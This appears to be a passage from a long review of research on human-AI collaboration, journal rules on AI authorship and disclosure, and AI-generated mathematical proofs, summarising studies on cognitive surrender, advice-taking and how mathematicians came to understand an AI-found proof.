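A quiz tournament had more favourable results. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players competed in teams with AI teammates whose accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 percent. On some questions, each team first agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AIs and gave a final answer. The teams did better with AI than either the people or the AIs did alone. In 5.5 percent of cases, they found the right answer when neither they nor the AIs had it at first, so they did more than choose between existing answers.

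The tournament gave people and AI a good chance to complement each other, because the question writers had aimed for questions that the two would find hard for different reasons, and the models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already old. Even so, when one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to a correct suggestion 64.5 percent of the time. The players seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation, though the AI could easily have made the same mistake.

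### Cognitive surrender

A person reviewing an AI's work can correct its errors only if she looks for them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little or no checking. Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave propose adding AI as System 3, which can support deliberation or replace it. They distinguish surrender, in which a person stops thinking, from offloading, in which she delegates part of a task but keeps thinking.

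The experiments used questions designed to have an appealing wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the appealing wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

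People opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7 percent of the time when the advice was right and 79.8 percent when it was wrong. People working alone answered 45.8 percent of the questions correctly. People with the chatbot scored 71.0 percent on questions where it was set to be right and 31.5 percent where it was set to be wrong.

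The 79.8 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Many people would have given its wrong answers anyway, so some who "followed" it had probably made the same mistake themselves. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is better evidence because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. If the chatbot affected only the questions on which people opened it, wrong advice lowered their accuracy on those questions by about 27 points, which is still a large effect.

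The experiment also can't show how much people checked the chatbot's answers. A person might have read the explanation, thought about it and been persuaded. It is also reasonable to trust a tool that is usually right, and Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Most people's experience with chatbots would not have prepared them for one that was wrong about half the time on short puzzles.

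People who had the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for those working alone, but their accuracy was only about 5 points higher.

A much larger study of AI use and confidence is less useful as evidence. Sarah Baldeo's paper, published in April 2026 in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*, reported on 1,923 adults who did work-like tasks with AI, and it received wide press coverage. Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* reports that the journal is investigating the paper. Critics said that some of the results appeared mathematically impossible and that one cited paper did not exist. Baldeo has supplied a replacement reference, a corrected figure and proof of ethics approval. The inquiry was still open in June 2026, and the results are not reliable evidence until it ends.

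### What incentives and feedback changed

Shaw and Nave's third experiment involved 450 people online. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, not just more suspicious.

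Even with incentives and feedback, people still followed most of the wrong advice they received. They scored 45.5 percent on questions where the chatbot was set to be wrong, while people with the same incentives scored 64.2 percent when answering without it. The experiment introduced money and feedback together, so it does not show which helped. Feedback is also harder to provide outside a laboratory, where people may not learn for months, if ever, that an answer was wrong.

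By the earlier formula, people need to reject wrong advice 5.7 times as often as correct advice to improve on an AI that is right 85 percent of the time. The control group's ratio was 1.6. With incentives and feedback, it rose to 5.4, just short of that threshold. The true ratio is somewhat lower, since people who rejected a wrong answer did not always find the right one. But people might reject fewer correct answers from an AI that was usually right, which would raise the ratio.

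### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Other experiments found that people trust AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from 10 datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. When AI advice contradicted their own judgement, people adopted it only 34 percent of the time if it was correct, and kept their own answer 80 percent of the time if it was wrong.

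Berger and colleagues' figures cover people who had already reached an answer that differed from the advice, while Shaw and Nave's participants chose to ask the chatbot, and many had probably not settled on an answer. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. People who form an opinion first seem less likely to follow advice, whether it is good or bad.

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI answer separately, which means no one has to judge advice. If they disagree, a second person decides without having been influenced by the AI. In all 10 datasets, this method beat the usual one of showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 points on average. When the first person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, the second person agreed with the AI 71 percent of the time.

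The method requires a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task, and that person has to be reasonably good at the task. It also does not guarantee complementarity, because in some datasets the AI alone was still more accurate. In those cases, a better procedure for involving people only reduced the loss of accuracy.

A strong AI may also discourage people from correcting it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls this a "dominance trap" and reports signs of it in seven clinical case studies. It also finds that a person and an AI can do better together than either would alone, even if the person sometimes defers too much, provided that the two tend to make different mistakes. So a somewhat less accurate AI could be a better partner for a doctor if she could notice its errors more easily.

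### Teams and groups of assistants

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can replace some of what a teammate contributes. In this field experiment, nearly 800 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product development problems, either alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist. The researchers randomly gave some of the individuals and some of the pairs access to AI.

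In the 2025 working paper, pairs without AI produced solutions rated 0.24 SD better than those of individuals without AI. Compared with the same baseline, solutions were rated 0.37 SD better for individuals with AI and 0.39 SD better for pairs with AI. A second person therefore added almost nothing to average quality once AI was available, although pairs with AI were more likely to produce the very best solutions. Without AI, technical specialists tended to propose technical solutions and commercial specialists commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI.

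AI helped people in the experiment, but the experiment did not test complementarity because no group consisted of AI alone. It also lasted only about a day, so it could not measure whether a colleague may be worth more over a year, for instance by remembering why an earlier product failed or by teaching a newcomer.

If one AI can do some of a colleague's work, several might do the work of a group. Kumar and colleagues' study of two writing assistants also included a mathematics experiment. Participants tried two problems, and all but the control group discussed each one with AI characters running on GPT-5.2. Bob, a tutor, gave hints. Alice understood the concepts but made arithmetic mistakes, and Charlie calculated accurately but misunderstood concepts. After playing Tetris for a minute, everyone worked on two similar problems alone.

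| AI characters during practice | Correct on the later test |
|---|---|
| None | about 42% |
| Alice and Charlie | about 48% |
| Bob | about 59% |
| All three | about 65% |

The tutor clearly helped. In the abstract, the researchers emphasise that all three together produced the best result, but the difference between that and the tutor alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.307). They wanted about 600 valid participants and got 315, because nearly half of those recruited failed attention and authenticity checks. The control group got no feedback and no time to discuss the problems, so the experiment does not compare AI with an ordinary explanation.

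Kumar and colleagues had a sensible reason for including characters who make mistakes, since a student who has to work out whether Alice or Charlie is right cannot just copy an answer. But participants with AI characters also reported more confusion, which could become a serious problem in work with many agents. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warn that a person supervising several agents may face more plausible suggestions than she can check.

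### AI as a thought partner

In most of these experiments, the AI gave an answer without knowing much about the person who received it. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, proposed a different kind of system, which they call a *thought partner*. It would have to meet three conditions:

- It understands the person, including her goals, her false beliefs, and her limits of time and attention.
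- The person understands it well enough to follow what it is doing.
- Both share an accurate picture of the problem and the world.

Collins and colleagues argue that developers should build explicit models of the person and the world into AI systems, instead of hoping that training on large amounts of text will produce them. They favour Bayesian models, which assign probabilities to possible explanations and update those probabilities as evidence comes in.

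Take the student who wrote the area of her fenced rectangle as x(40 − x). She may have made a careless slip, or she may think that only one side meets the wall. Suppose the system starts by giving the slip a probability of 70 percent and the misunderstanding 30 percent. It then sets her a similar problem. A student who misunderstands would repeat the mistake 90 percent of the time, and one who had slipped only 10 percent of the time. If she repeats it, the probability that she misunderstands becomes

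(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

The system should now ask her to draw the fence, since telling her to check her algebra would probably not help. If an expert had made the same mistake once, the system might just point to the missing side.

To do this in practice, a thought partner would need a record of what each person has worked on and good estimates of how people with different beliefs behave. It would also need to identify each person's goals. A student who asks for help may want to finish her homework, pass a test or understand algebra, and each goal requires different help. Her messages may not show which matters most to her, and she may not have decided.

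The model of the person can also be wrong. If the system mistakes a nurse's uncertain English for a lack of medical knowledge, it may leave out details she needs, and she may never find out. It could also keep giving easy hints to a student it once classified as weak at algebra after she has stopped needing them. A system that knows what people already believe could win their trust by agreeing with them, much as the quiz teams took an AI's agreement as confirmation. The same knowledge would make it better at manipulating them, which is one of the risks that safeguards for such systems have to address.

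The second condition can be hard to meet because an explanation can be easy to follow without helping anyone judge the answer. In the quiz tournament, coherent reasoning was a sign that an AI's answer was correct, but players were more influenced by superficial features such as quotations. When explanations pointed to specific clues in the question, though, players were more likely to abandon wrong answers.

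Collins and colleagues proposed a research programme, not a tested product. Language models have since become far better at solving problems, mostly without the explicit world models they recommended, which weakens that part of their argument. Their case for modelling the person is less affected, because a system can solve the fence problem perfectly and still be unable to explain why the student got it wrong. A good test would compare the same AI with and without a model of the user, measuring how many of the AI's errors people catch and how well they later perform without the AI.

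## Who counts as the author of a scientific paper

Scientists who solve a problem with an AI model's help have to decide whose names go on the paper. Authors get credit, which they need for jobs, promotions and grants. They are also accountable for the work, so they must be able to explain and defend it, and answer for it if it turns out to be wrong.

Major journals generally refuse to list an AI as an author. They disagree much more about how much of the work an AI may do and what the human authors must disclose.

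### Four criteria for authorship

The best-known rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, or ICMJE. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* reserves authorship for people who meet all four of these criteria:

1. They contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. They drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
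3. They gave final approval to the published version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, and to ensure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Raising money for a study, supervising the group in a general way or correcting the language is not enough for authorship. Contributors who don't qualify as authors are thanked in the acknowledgements.

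AI can do much of what the first two criteria describe. For example, a model might propose the hypothesis for a study of sleep and blood pressure, run the statistics and write the first draft. If a doctoral student did this work, ICMJE would expect her colleagues to let her take part in the final approval too, so that they couldn't use the criteria to keep her off the paper. An AI agent could also send a message approving the final version, but it would mean little. An author's approval matters because she could have refused it, and because her reputation suffers if the paper is wrong.

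ICMJE says chatbots should not be authors "because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) adds in its *Generative AI Policy* that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences. Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues (2023), who edit bioethics and humanities journals, give a broader reason in *Editors’ statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*. They connect accountability with the idea of scholarship as a community of people engaged in responsible thinking.

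Being responsible for a paper involves both answering questions about it and bearing the consequences of its mistakes. An AI model can often answer the questions. It may explain an analysis more patiently than a professor who has moved on to another project, though its explanation may not match what it did. But it can't bear consequences as a researcher does, because a university cannot discipline it and it has no career to lose. The company that built it could suffer some embarrassment, but never agreed to answer for the paper. Better models alone will not change this, because the objection does not depend on how often they make mistakes.

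### ICMJE's rules of January 2026

ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January by adding a section to its recommendations. The section's opening part, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, tells authors, reviewers and editors to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose.

Authors have to describe their use of AI in the cover letter and, where applicable, in the paper itself. They report help with writing in the acknowledgements, and help with data collection, analysis or figures in the methods. Putting AI in the acknowledgements is slightly odd, because ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from everyone named there, in case readers think those people endorse the paper. An entry about AI can't imply endorsement, so it only serves to inform the reader.

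ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* also requires authors to check and edit what the AI produced, make sure the text and images contain no plagiarism, and credit quoted material. They may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Failing to disclose AI use "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances", so an honest oversight might not count as misconduct.

Reviewers are outside experts who judge a manuscript before publication. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* requires them to follow the journal's AI policy or ask permission before using AI, tell the journal if they used it, and check that its output is valid. They may upload a manuscript to a system that might not keep it confidential only if the journal explicitly permits it. The JAMA Network's medical journals are stricter and never allow reviewers to enter manuscripts or reviews into external AI platforms, according to RheumNow,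 a rheumatology news site.

Some Chinese journals are more concerned about who judges a manuscript. In *多家期刊发布AI使用规范*, a report for the news site The Paper, Yue (2026) describes the rules that *Vocational and Technical Education* published in July. Without the journal's permission, reviewers may not have AI read or evaluate a manuscript, and AI may not write the review. A model running on the reviewer's own computer would keep the manuscript private, but if the reviewer copied its assessment, the author would still not get an expert's opinion.

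ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* tells editors to ask authors about AI use, to make the journal's policy known, and to tell authors if the journal uses AI for copy-editing. Editors are also responsible for the accuracy of extras such as podcasts and patient summaries that the journal makes with AI. ICMJE warns them that authors might not admit to using AI even when asked.

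### How much of the work AI may do

ICMJE sets no limit on AI's share of a paper. It regards correcting spelling and grammar as generally acceptable and wants editors to judge AI-generated content in the context of the work. An author could therefore rely heavily on AI and still follow the rules, provided she meets the four authorship criteria, checks everything and reports her use of AI.

The open-access publisher PLOS takes a similar approach. By April 2026, it required authors to name their AI tools, explain how they validated the output and specify which parts of the work it affected, according to Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines*. Any interpretation in the paper had to reflect the authors' own ideas. Authors did not have to disclose help with spelling and grammar, according to Manusights. On 2 December 2026, PLOS's medical journal published an editorial on recent updates to these policies,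 *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026). It presents the updates as a way to give authors, reviewers and readers more clarity about AI use and disclosure.

The requirement to explain validation is particularly useful because it gives reviewers something they can check, such as "We reran every test in separate software." A reviewer who reads only "We used a chatbot for the statistics" knows to be careful but has nothing specific to check.

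The JAMA Network updated its rules on AI in August 2026. According to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), the new rules give reasons for prohibiting some uses and stress that authors remain responsible for accuracy. Authors may not have AI write opinion pieces or letters, which must contain a person's own insight, and may use AI-made clinical images only as part of a disclosed research method. The ban on AI-written opinion pieces makes sense because readers want to know what the author thinks.

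The *European Journal of International Law* (EJIL) goes further by requiring, in its policy of July 2026, that the named authors' intellectual contribution clearly outweigh the AI's. The policy also rules out a paper if the AI did enough that a human in its place would deserve to be a co-author. These two standards can give different results. A junior colleague who did a fifth of the work might well deserve co-authorship, so a paper in which AI did that much would fail the second standard even though the human contribution was four times as large.

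Kato (2026), in *Generating the New World*, a post on the journal's own blog, objects that legal scholars have no clear practice to base this on. They often cannot say whether a human research assistant deserves co-authorship or only thanks, since even collecting the literature requires judging what is relevant. Someone who did not see the work would find it even harder to decide. Kato also thinks that such an unclear standard, combined with a duty to disclose and the threat of severe sanctions, could hold back useful changes in how scholars work. By contrast, Ridi, in *Can We See Generative AI in International Law Blogging?*, calls the policy "carefully worded and wisely narrow".

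Kato's objection about clarity is strong. ICMJE's criteria are also vague about what counts as a "substantial" contribution, but ICMJE lets the people who did the work decide and sends disputes to their institution. EJIL's rule requires comparing a person with a machine, and only the person can report what happened.

Still, EJIL's policy protects accurate credit for ideas, which ICMJE's accountability rule does not. A scholar who publishes an AI's argument, checks it thoroughly and can defend every line is fully accountable, but readers will credit her with an idea she did not have. More than 30 international relations journals have signed a joint commitment, IA over AI, to value human intellectual work over AI in what they publish. Two of them started the initiative in the summer of 2026, and each journal has its own detailed rules.

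D'Aspremont (2026), in *Against the Suspicion of Machines*, thinks this approach rests on a romantic myth of the author as a single, sovereign mind. He argues that scholars never wrote that way, and that critics of AI would do better to object to its environmental impact or the concentration of capital behind it. He is right that authors have always had help. But a journal can accept this and still want someone to answer for the result, and a hiring committee can reasonably want to know whether a candidate came up with the ideas in her papers.

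### Journals that refuse AI polishing

In October 2026, several Chinese journals announced that they would reject papers even if AI had only polished the language. *多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件，润色也不行* (Zhong, 2026), also for The Paper, reports on three of the announcements. *Wutaishan Research* refuses any paper that AI generated, rewrote, polished or translated. Its editors had received submissions with empty content, altered quotations, and invented references and historical facts. The journals of Shenyang Normal University, including the natural science edition, have suspended acceptance of papers that AI helped to write, because more and more authors were using it without disclosing it.

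The editors of *Qingnian Xuebao* (*Youth Journal*) argue that an idea cannot be separated from its wording, so if AI helped with the wording, the paper no longer fully shows the author's original thinking. They say they welcome "handmade" manuscripts.

In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, AI rewriting made people's political opinions look more confident and more extreme. Something similar could easily happen in a scientific paper. An author might write that people who slept less had higher blood pressure, and the AI might change this to "short sleep raises blood pressure". The new sentence is smoother, but the author would now be claiming that lack of sleep is the cause, which her data may not show.

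A paper's ideas can usually be separated from its wording. Otherwise, nobody could translate a paper, and even a human editor who tidied a paragraph would damage its originality. Changing the words sometimes changes the claim, so authors should check every change, whether an AI or a human editor made it. The argument that ideas and wording are inseparable seems more convincing for a philosophy essay, where a choice of word may be the argument, than for a report of a chemical's melting point.

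A ban on polishing text with AI would hurt the many authors who write for English-language journals in a second language. ICMJE says AI can be very helpful to them. A ban would probably do less harm at journals that publish mostly in Chinese for Chinese scholars.

Other Chinese journals have looser rules. Yue reports that *Consumer Economics* allows AI for literature searches, proofreading, formatting and polishing, as long as authors disclose the tool and how they used it. The research design, arguments, data analysis and conclusions must be the authors' own. These rules already exclude most of what the editors of *Wutaishan Research* complained about, such as invented references. Banning polishing as well would help only if editors could enforce the ban, and *Qingnian Xuebao* admits that it cannot reliably identify AI's involvement even in papers it has already published. The journal holds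 authors responsible for any resulting problems.

### Signing a paper without understanding it

If AI can't be an author because it can't be accountable, a person who signs an AI's paper without being able to explain it may not qualify either. The clearest case is a person who asks an AI agent for a paper and submits it unread. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) describes such a submission to SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. A language model had written the whole paper, and its listed authors confirmed that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether such papers could get past human referees, and planned to use the referees' comments to train their paper-writing model.

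These authors neither drafted the paper nor reviewed it critically, so they would fail ICMJE's criteria even if accountability were set aside. The AI also fails the criteria, so the paper has no author by ICMJE's standards.

A harder case is a doctor who designs a study, has AI do the statistics, and reads and edits the paper carefully but can't explain the statistical method. Doctors have long signed papers with statistics they could not follow. The doctor in this case arguably meets the first three criteria. She has also agreed to make sure that someone investigates any questions, and ICMJE does not explicitly require her to be able to answer them all herself.

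But when they did, one of the authors was usually a statistician. ICMJE expects each author to be able to say which co-author is responsible for which part, and to have confidence in the integrity of her co-authors' contributions. If AI did the statistics, the doctor can name the tool but not a responsible person, so she doesn't meet ICMJE's expectations, even if she signs in good faith. She could solve the problem by asking a statistician to check the analysis thoroughly and take responsibility for it.

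Accountability in the full sense requires someone who can answer questions about the paper and be punished if it is wrong. A signer who cannot explain the paper meets only the second condition, so journals have a reason to reject her as well as an AI, which might be able to answer but cannot be punished. The threat of punishment is still a reasonable argument for accepting her signature, and it explains why a human signature is worth more than an AI's. Company directors sign accounts that other people prepared, and the threat makes them careful. But it works only if the signer has a reputation to lose and some way of checking the work, and it does little for a reader who wants to know why the authors left out 40 patients.

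Human authors have often fallen short of this standard too. In *ghostwriting*, someone who did much of the writing is not named on the paper. In *honorary authorship*, someone who contributed too little, such as a department head, is listed as an author. A paper written by an AI and signed by a person who was not involved in the work combines the two.

| Case | Who did the work | Who can explain it |
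|---|---|---|
| Ghostwriting | Researchers, with an unnamed writer | Usually the named researchers |
| Honorary authorship | The other authors | The other authors |
| AI paper with an uninvolved signer | Mostly the AI | No named person |

Ghostwriting can hide a company's influence on a paper and deprive the writer of credit. When AI writes the text, there is no human writer to deprive of credit, so disclosing its use solves most of the problem. Disclosure doesn't solve honorary authorship, because someone who signs a paper and discloses that AI did everything still hasn't done the work.

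The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* notes that ICMJE's criteria are "not always practical" now that papers involve many disciplines and often paid writers who help to frame and analyse the research. This makes it harder to treat AI as a unique threat to authorship. But when humans are given honorary authorship, there is usually still at least one author who understands the work, whereas heavy use of AI may leave none.

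### The case for detailed disclosure

Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed statements of AI use. He became convinced this was urgent while serving on SODA's programme committee. The conference received about 50 percent more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers he had to review, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of those were obviously bad, but the others were harder to recognise. One got good scores from experts who read its polished opening pages and did not notice that the later proofs had no substance.

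SODA required authors to disclose AI use, but Kretschmer found the rule too vague to be useful. Authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and only a few of those who disclosed their AI use gave enough detail to help a reviewer. He does not expect better disclosure to solve all these problems, but thinks scientists should err on the side of giving too much detail.

In his own essay, for example, he states that he used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find and check facts, including examples of earlier computer use in mathematics and relevant legal precedents. He also used it to recall words and to help with the bibliography, and he did all the writing himself. A reader who doubts a legal precedent therefore knows that an AI helped to find it. Similarly, a referee who read in a mathematics paper that AI had proposed the proof of one lemma and that two authors had checked it by hand would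 know where to look first.

Critics argue that disclosure rules can penalise honesty. Suppose 40 of 100 authors used AI in their submissions and 6 of them admit it. If an editor treats those 6 with suspicion, she discourages disclosure and misses the other 34. Under a rule like EJIL's, she could even reject a paper on the evidence of an honest account of what the AI did. Journals could reduce this problem by promising not to count permitted uses against authors, though reviewers might still do so unintentionally.

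The threshold for disclosure is also unclear. Under the April rules, PLOS did not require authors to disclose that they had used AI to correct commas, but ICMJE tells authors to disclose whether and how they used AI, and mentions no exception for grammar. *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, a letter to the editor of *JAMA*, asks whether scientists have established what meaningful and appropriate use of AI is. If they haven't, the letter argues, disclosures may not help anyone judge how AI affects the validity of research.

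This is a good argument for clearer rules, but a weak one against disclosure. Even without a complete theory of appropriate use, it is clear that readers should know when AI analysed the data. PLOS's exemption for spelling and grammar seems sensible, because readers will stop reading disclosure statements if every author reports using AI to correct punctuation.

### How many authors disclose

*Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) examined 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals of the BMJ Group, a British medical publisher, and found that only 5.7 percent disclosed AI use. Earlier studies had estimated AI use at between 28 and 76 percent. If those estimates applied to the BMJ manuscripts, roughly one in thirteen to one in five of the papers that used AI disclosed it.

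The estimates vary so widely that the earlier studies probably counted different things. A researcher who once asked a chatbot for a synonym might count as a user in one survey and not in another. So the calculation gives only a rough idea of how much AI use goes unreported, though even the lowest estimate is about five times the disclosed rate.

The JAMA Network's figures are similar. Authors disclosed AI use in only 3.3 percent of submissions, according to *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a MedPage Today article. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues explain in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that the network's journals have required authors and reviewers to answer questions about AI since 2023, so authors did not have to remember to volunteer the information. Perlis believes that authors underreport their use.

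Correcting or refining language was the most common use of AI that JAMA authors disclosed, at 68 percent. It may be their main use, but it is also the least embarrassing to admit, and authors who had AI write their discussion section may have been less willing to say so. Others may not have disclosed polishing because they thought it did not count. The figures don't show whether authors hid their use or were confused about what to report. The difference matters because a clearer question would help confused authors but not stop those who intend to hide their use.

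The submissions in both studies predate ICMJE's warning that nondisclosure may count as misconduct. Repeating the BMJ study with submissions from late 2026 would show whether disclosure rates had changed since the warning.

### A paper rejected for sounding like AI

Editors who do not trust authors' statements may start judging by style. *邓履翔：合规使用生成式AI，核验与责任不能缺位* (Wang, 2026) reports a talk given on 24 October 2026 by Deng Lüxiang, who runs the editorial office of an English-language journal on transport safety at Central South University in China. Deng said he had typed an entire paper himself, but an editor rejected it because he or she thought the style looked like AI's. Deng discussed the matter with the journal and later submitted the paper elsewhere.

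An author in his position has almost no defence, because he cannot prove that he did not use AI. Drafts might help, but he may not have kept them. A stricter policy would not have protected him either, because a ban on AI polishing would give an editor one more reason to reject a paper that merely sounds polished. Kretschmer also relied partly on his own judgement when he counted AI-heavy papers, but he looked at whether the proofs had any content, which is a better test than style.

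Deng does not oppose AI, and he drafted the slides for his talk with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He then checked the references and deleted what he thought was inaccurate. He advises authors to do the same with their papers, because some manuscripts still contain the words "Regenerate response", copied from a chatbot's screen, and others cite papers that do not exist. Deng adds that authors have to open each reference and see whether it supports the claim, as well as confirm that it exists.

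An editor could apply the same test to any suspicious paper by choosing three references and asking the author how each supports the text. An author like Deng could answer easily, and so could someone who had used AI and checked its work.

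## Human understanding of AI-produced research

A proof found by an AI model can be much harder to check than a paper's references, which an author can check in an afternoon. AI models now solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and computer science. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of code.

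*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that two more results followed within days. OpenAI and Anthropic both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. OpenAI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers has to grow with their size.

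Nobody is going to read 17.4 million lines, so mathematicians have to decide how much of such a proof people need to understand.

### How people came to understand one AI proof

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a smaller result, but people have gone further in understanding its proof. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, posed it with Andris Ambainis in 2009. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about a long random string of 0s and 1s with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs.

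After T looks, the quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits of the string, with a degree of at most 2T. An ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one if it can estimate this probability from a few bits. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example with four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The *influence* of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all possible strings. It is 0.5² = 0.25 for x₄, 0.02 each for x₁ and x₂, and 0.01 for x₃. The ordinary computer should therefore read x₄ first. This narrows the probability to between 0.1 and 0.4 if x₄ is 0, and to between 0.6 and 0.9 if it is 1.

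According to the conjecture, if the polynomial's value varies much at all, some bit has a fairly large influence, however long the string is. The ordinary computer can then keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the probability hardly depends on the rest.

Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran a non-public Anthropic model in its own research system and had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. If no one had checked it, the proof would have left everyone roughly where they were in 2019, when Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the same conjecture that turned out to be wrong. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson wrote that their 19-page paper looked clear, though he had not yet studied it carefully.

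The new proof also passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. This makes a mistake in the argument very unlikely. But a person still has to read the statement that Lean checked, to make sure it matches the conjecture. If the formal version had accidentally covered only strings of a fixed length, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of a much easier statement. The statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so people can check them even when the proof has millions of lines.

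Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August, then read the proof, sent PSI comments and wrote a shorter exposition. Beyond what a Lean certificate provides, they could say which earlier ideas the proof combines, and other researchers can now learn the method and try it on other problems.

Aaronson announced the proof on his blog before he had understood it (Aaronson 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). He says he believes it because of the Lean certificate and the experts' reading, and that he is no longer an expert on his own conjecture. Mathematicians have always relied on each other in this way, but it works only if somebody has understood the proof.

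Someone also has to understand what the theorem means. After the announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured was impossible. It does not affect the best-known quantum algorithm, Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers. Checking the proof in Lean could not have settled the argument, because both men accepted that the theorem was true.

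The Aaronson-Ambainis proof was a favourable case because four people had just been working on the same problem. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once, some with Lean certificates. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had understood any of the proofs by the next day. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for much of her career. She told him the proof read like something written on psychedelics, with a lot of name-dropping of earlier work.

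Proofs like this can slow other people down. A respondent to *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) needed to understand a fully AI-generated paper to continue their own project. The respondent couldn't understand the statement of the main theorem, none of the paper's human authors could explain it much better, and the project had been stuck for several weeks.

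### True results or people who understand them

Mathematicians disagreed about the purpose of proofs long before AI could write them. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved in 1976 with a long computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof came from people wanting to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

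Thurston also recalled that early in his career, after he proved a series of theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, other mathematicians left the field even though it still had plenty of good questions. He came to believe that he had given people answers when they wanted understanding, and in later work he put much more effort into explaining. An AI company that releases hundreds of proofs in a day could lead mathematicians to leave many fields at once.

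*Navigating the AI crisis* (Aougab, 2026) describes and then rejects the opposing view, that the truth matters regardless of who or what finds it. If that view is right, mathematics can flourish without mathematicians, and society should divide its mathematics budget according to who or what is best at producing true theorems.

People can benefit from a result without understanding it. Most people who use a theorem have never read its proof. Anyone trying to multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4 can now stop, even if they do not understand why it is impossible. Patients care more about whether a drug works than about whether anyone can explain how. Avasthi (2026), who writes about open science, complains that limits on submissions make the amount of science entering the record depend on human capacity rather than on how much science people are doing. But even Avasthi expects people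 to choose the questions and judge the results.

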